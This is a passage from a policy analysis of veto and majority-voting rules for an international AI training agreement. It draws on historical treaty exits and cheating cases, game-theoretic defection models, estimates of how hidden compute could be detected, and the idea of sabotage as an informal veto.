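The distinction is less clear when a state mainly objects because it will fall behind. If B fears A's lead more than A's model, guaranteed access to the model removes part of the harm B objects to, so asking for it isn't corrupt. A state can also demand conditions that make the run safer, such as another month of tests or a place for its own evaluators in the laboratory. An agreement should make it easy for states to make demands like these and difficult for them to trade away safety objections for other benefits.

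### Keeping payment out of the safety vote

Requiring states to give written reasons for objecting and for withdrawing an objection would help a little, because other governments would see when a state had changed its vote without new evidence.

Hungary's conduct suggests that this is not enough. In December 2023 one of Orbán's advisers said openly that Hungary could drop its opposition to the aid if the EU released Hungary's funds. A government that isn't embarrassed to sell its veto won't be deterred by having to explain itself, and a more discreet one can invent technical reasons. Rules requiring members to disclose side payments would face a similar problem, because the United States' use of the IMF and World Bank suggests that governments can route favours through channels that are hard to trace.

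A stronger remedy is for the treaty to fix each member's share of profits and terms of access before any run comes to a vote, so that no state can improve them by objecting. But shares that depend on approval would give every member a reason to vote yes. If B receives 15 whenever a run goes ahead, it will favour a run whose expected harm to it is 10, even though it would have opposed the same run on safety grounds alone.

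Payments should therefore be the same whether or not a run is approved. The leading AI states could pay a fixed annual sum into a common fund or give other members access to existing models. Access to a future model does depend on approval, since the model won't exist if members refuse the run. Negotiators could limit the resulting incentive to approve by making access to existing models generous enough that a new one adds relatively little.

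States could also decide in advance which test results will stop a run. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in AI's share of AI research, and on which development steps would slow or pause when those signs appeared. When they made the agreement, neither government would know for certain whose laboratory would set off the first warning. If the pause then took effect automatically, states would have less opportunity to demand concessions for their votes than if it required a new vote. The members would still have to decide when to lift the pause, and any state whose consent was needed could again demand concessions.

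## Do outvoted states cheat or leave?

An outvoted state can still refuse to obey the decision. Supporters of vetoes often argue that majority voting is therefore useless against a great power, which would leave the agreement or carry on training in secret if it lost the vote.

An outvoted state can respond in three main ways. It can leave openly, use a legal opt-out that exempts it from the decision while it remains a member, or run a clandestine programme. Other members can see an exit or an opt-out and react at once, whereas a clandestine programme might give the state years of unobserved work.

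A state may also do any of these things after losing a vote for reasons other than the loss. If it was already building a forbidden weapon, a veto would have protected it from condemnation without making it comply.

| State and agreement | Response | Part played by a lost vote |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear weapons | Clandestine programme in the 1980s | None |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Clandestine programme from about 1973 | None |
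| North Korea, nuclear weapons | Clandestine work, then exit in 2003 | Affected the timing of its exit |
| Iran, nuclear weapons | Undeclared work, then less access for inspectors | Contributed to the loss of access |
| Norway, whaling | Opt-out from 1982 | Main cause |
| Japan, whaling | Opt-out, then exit in 2019 | Main cause |
| Iceland, whaling | Exit in 1992, return with an exemption in 2002 | Main cause |
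| United States, seabed mining | Never joined, now issues its own licences | Small |

### Two weapons programmes that no vote provoked

In 1969, Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to build nuclear weapons. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret effort to make a bomb. IAEA inspectors kept checking the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong with it. The effort lasted about a decade, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to give inspectors much wider access.

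No international body had outvoted Iraq before it started its secret nuclear weapons program, so a different voting rule would not have stopped the program, but better inspections might have. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to places a state has not declared, although each state chooses whether to accept it.

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to write. The convention opened for signature in 1972, and within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir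 Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union cheated for about fifteen years even though it had every formal protection against being outvoted.

Soviet whaling fleets also cheated, on a smaller scale. Between 1948 and the 1970s they killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. The fraud started decades before the vote that banned commercial whaling, and most of it ended after 1972, when foreign observers began to sail with the fleets.

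### North Korea and the notice rule

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody votes on whether its reasons are good enough.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board asked for access to two suspicious sites, and about two weeks later North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice that June, during talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It left the IAEA itself in June 1994, three days after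 the Board cut off most technical aid.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium production. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and halted fuel shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, four days after another critical resolution by the IAEA Board, it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It tested a bomb in 2006. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

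The Board's decisions probably affected when North Korea left, but North Korea had broken the rules before the Board made any of those decisions. If a consensus rule had let a friendly state block them, other governments would have had less warning, and North Korea would probably still have had its plutonium.

The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing state to give up its large chip clusters during the notice period. North Korea's conduct suggests that a government determined to leave an AI agreement would not do this, so a notice period is useful mainly as a warning. The agreement should at least specify that a state which suspends its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

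### Iran after the votes and the bombs

Iran also broke the rules before the Board voted against it. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, three years before the Board found Iran in non-compliance. But when the Board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran resumed enriching uranium and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access.

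After the Board's finding in June 2025, Iran announced that it would build another enrichment site. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined the bombing nine days later, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. That November, after a further Board resolution, Iran cancelled its September agreement to restore inspections.

Later in September 2026, after the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. By November, Iran's leaders were intensely debating the question, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could pass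 a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Iran was still a member of the treaty in early December.

It is hard to tell how much of Iran's push to leave the treaty comes from the votes and how much from the attacks on its nuclear sites. The timing of the September bill points to the vote. But being bombed while in a treaty also gives a government an obvious reason to doubt the value of membership, and one of the lawmakers who want to leave questioned the treaty's relevance because of the attacks, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

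Iran's response also falls between exit and secrecy. It stayed in the treaty but openly reduced what inspectors could see, which made any secret work harder to detect. An outvoted AI power could do the same, so an agreement should treat refusing inspectors as a breach, even without proof of forbidden training.

### The whaling states' legal ways out

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from 1986, just over the three-quarters majority it needed. Under the whaling convention, a member that formally objects within 90 days does not have to follow such a decision. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, four of the seven states that voted no, objected.

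Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to bar Japanese boats from American fishing grounds, then kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption. In September 2018 the Commission rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan announced three months later that it would leave, and it left in June 2019.

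Iceland voted against the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling but did not object in time. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempts it from the ban.

These are the clearest cases of states acting because they were outvoted, and their responses were mostly open and legal. The whaling ban still worked fairly well. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s and have killed roughly 2,000 or fewer in most years since. When Japan left, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and it now whales only in its own waters.

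An opt-out would be much more dangerous in an AI agreement than in a whaling one. Norway's exemption affects the whales that Norway catches, but a single unsafe training run could harm everyone. An AI agreement therefore shouldn't offer an opt-out from the cap itself. The drawback is that a state in Norway's position would then have to obey, leave or cheat.

### Mining licences from a state that never joined

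In 1982, 130 states voted to adopt the treaty that created the International Seabed Authority. The United States was one of four that voted against it, largely because it disliked the rules on mining. It has never ratified the treaty and is not a member of the Authority, so the members cannot outvote it there.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 US law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been waiting for the International Seabed Authority to finish its mining code, applied within days. In January 2026 the US ocean agency changed its rules to let companies apply to explore and to mine in a single step. China and other members of the Authority object that no country may license such mining on its own.

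The company turned to Washington less because of any vote than because the Authority's members had argued for years without adopting rules. A laboratory tired of waiting for approval could likewise move its project to a country outside an AI agreement. Vetoes would make this more likely, since they would leave more applications unapproved.

### How often states leave

Formal withdrawal is fairly rare. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties since 1945. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals across 493 international organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year.

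In one study of withdrawals from international organisations, states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other important members had already left. Rising nationalism at home was not the main driver. *Exit from International Organizations*, a 2025 book by the same researchers, argues that governments often withdraw, or threaten to, in order to bargain for changes to an organisation.

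A member whose views differ from the others' will tend to lose votes, so the first finding gives some support to the worry about outvoted states. But the study did not measure lost votes directly. Organisations also avoid holding votes that might drive out a major member, so the record probably contains few of the cases that matter most.

Past exits may also understate the risk that states will leave. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies at once. That is about a third of the number of exits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found over seven decades, though not all 66 bodies would count as organisations in their data. If one major power's exit from an AI agreement made others more likely to leave, it could end the pause by itself.

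### Which decisions losers will obey

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), Maggi and Morelli find that unanimity may be the only rule members will follow without an outside enforcer. In their model, members vote repeatedly on whether to take some action together. A member that defies a vote avoids the burden of taking part but loses the benefits of future cooperation. If members care enough about the future, they can sustain the majority rule that would serve them best on average. If they don't, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity, because a state that has voted for an action is usually willing to carry it out.

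Suppose membership will be worth 2 to a state in each future year, and the state values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. Its future membership is then worth 18 today, so it would obey a decision that made it lose 10 but defy one that made it lose 25. A government that thinks one training run could decide its place in the world would see a refusal to approve that run as a very large loss, so the threat of losing the benefits of membership might not be enough to make it comply.

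This is a good argument for unanimity when a vote asks states to do something new, such as accept a lower cap. It is much weaker when the cap stays in place unless everyone agrees to raise it. If State B vetoes State A's run, A has to keep obeying a limit it wants to exceed, just as it would after losing a majority vote. Unanimity also blocks far more safe runs than a simple majority does, so a state that applies often would have more to resent.

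Veto rules protect a major power from new restrictions but expose it to more refusals when it seeks approval to scale up. Supporters of vetoes tend to mention only the protection when they argue that majority voting drives states to leave.

### When staying is worth more than racing

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when a power would break an AI agreement. Two rivals each decide whether to keep to the rules or violate them in secret. Once one discovers the other's violation, it abandons the rules too and the two race.

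The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to defect. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. Staying is stable when defecting is worth less than cooperating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). They base the second figure partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They set theirs higher because they expect a race without coordination to be more dangerous. With these numbers, a state should stay as long as its chance of winning by defecting is below 0.74, or odds of about 3 to 1. They think monitoring could probably expose a violation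 soon enough to keep the chance below that.

One of their printed thresholds is wrong. They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the odds of winning, if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). But a state that was certain to win would stay only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) were below 1, so the correct condition is that P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%. If winning is worth 4, it is 75%, not 25%, so the printed formula understates the risk needed to keep states cooperating when winning is very tempting. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 limit.

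The model can be extended to a state that has lost a vote. Suppose the state now values staying at 0.8 instead of 1, because the agreement has stopped a run it wanted. The right-hand side of the condition falls to 0.8 and the limit on P(W|D) to 0.59.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Highest safe chance of winning, before the vote | After losing the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 59% |
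| 1.5 | 30% | 95% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 30% | 71% | 57% |

If two equal powers start racing at the same moment, each has about a 50% chance of winning. A state that cheated would have roughly the same chance if its rival caught it at once. In the third row, the limit after a lost vote is below 50%, so even perfect monitoring would not keep the state in. With the first row's numbers, this would happen only if the value of staying fell below 0.675.

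A state that is already ahead may leave openly rather than cheat in secret. If State A has a 65% chance of winning an open race, the first row implies that it would stay before the vote and leave after it. Better inspections would not change that decision. The other members would have to make the agreement worth more to A, for example through the fixed payments from the previous section, or convince A that a race is more dangerous than it thinks.

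The limits also depend on the assumption that defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. Most governments would prefer defeat to catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3, the first row's limits drop from 74% to 68% before the vote and from 59% to 49% after it.

An agreement's enforcement method also affects P(W|D). If inspectors can only observe, both powers keep chips that they could quickly turn to forbidden training. Each could then respond quickly to the other's violation, but the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. If locks in the chips block forbidden training, cheating is harder, but a state that found a way around the locks might gain a large lead while its rival's chips remained locked.

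The model suggests that an agreement can survive a state losing one vote if states fear a race and can expose cheating quickly. It does not show which voting rule is best, because a state blocked by a veto may value staying at 0.8, just as an outvoted state does.

### How soon others would find a hidden AI project

No one has a well-tested estimate of how long a hidden AI project could last. Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead estimates how large one could be.

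Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that other states could detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips or equivalent, mainly from satellite images. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Public sources identify the owners of about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Investigators could probably trace all but around a million of the rest.

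At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, so a state could complete a forbidden run long before anyone inspected the site. One run of that size would not decide a race, so the agreement's main protection would be finding the site before the state had used it for many runs.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) sets a target of finding hidden training within about two years, and is one of the few papers to set a time limit. Parshall reasons that a longer run is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. The two-year figure assumes that an agreement has slowed progress. At today's pace, the longest run worth starting would be much shorter.

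Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, analysts using electricity data would need inspectors to visit about as many American sites as the US workplace safety agency does, roughly 30,000 a year. A government could do this to check its own companies, though it would be expensive. The method would help less if the government itself were cheating, because it would control the electricity records and the inspectors' access.

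The most optimistic work is *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. It describes a joint American and Chinese regime under which investigators locate about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan. The group calculates that a state training AI in secret on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

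In a follow-up to its *Plan A*, AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes AI research about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same ratio holds for larger cuts, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would be about 26 times slower, so six months of progress would take about 13 years. Across the 80% range, it would take between about 5 and 22 years. The group stresses that it remains uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions.

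These figures describe how long a hidden project would take to become dangerous, so they are more encouraging than the detection estimates alone. They assume that the hidden project is small, that its rivals keep their lead, and that dangerous AI will still require a lot of computing power. The last assumption becomes less true as training methods improve.

People may be better than satellites at finding hidden projects. A defector exposed the Soviet biological programme, and an opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and think states could have them ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a project spread over very many small sites would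 probably need many accomplices. An agreement that protected whistleblowers and gave them asylum could therefore end a secret programme much sooner, but the Soviet case shows that a state can keep thousands of people quiet for years.

### Why states resist being watched

Inspections can also give a state a reason to refuse an agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rivals learn how to attack it. Often no arrangement does both. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War.

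According to a War on the Rocks article, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests because they would have required intrusive checks. The Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Computing power may be easier to check, according to the article, because data centres are visible and chips could use cryptography to prove how a state has used them without disclosing training details.

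If that technology works, it will ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for declared data centres. It will help much less with finding undeclared ones, because inspectors may need to search military bases. A majority that ordered such a search could lead a state that was not cheating to leave. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on a procedure for sensitive sites before any suspicion arises. The procedure could, for instance, let inspectors check for large numbers of AI chips without seeing anything else.

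### Sabotage as an informal veto

Some strategists think rival states already have a kind of veto over one another's AI projects without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival about to achieve dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. The attacks could range from covert interference with training to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it roughly describes the current position of the leading AI powers.

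If the majority approved State A's run over State B's objection, B could still try to stop it. This would be an asymmetric veto that needed no vote.

The main objection is that a state may not know when to strike. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which British and American aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the evidence. AI will probably leave no comparable trace when it crosses a dangerous threshold. A state might therefore strike a harmless project or wait too long to strike a dangerous one.

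The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state relying on sabotage has to attack first, over something its rival is doing on its own territory. The rival might respond by hiding or dispersing its data centres, or by going to war.

The bombing of Iran in 2025 is the closest recent example of using force to enforce limits on a technology. It damaged known nuclear sites, but inspectors then lost access to them, and Iranian lawmakers began drafting bills to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike Iran, China could retaliate against the United States on roughly equal terms, which makes an American attack on its data centres less likely and a threat of one harder to believe.

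Sabotage is also a poor way to raise an honest doubt about safety, because a state planning it has to keep its evidence and intentions secret. The developer therefore has no chance to correct its own mistake or the state's. With a formal veto, the state has to object before the run starts, and the technical body can answer its reasons or propose another test.
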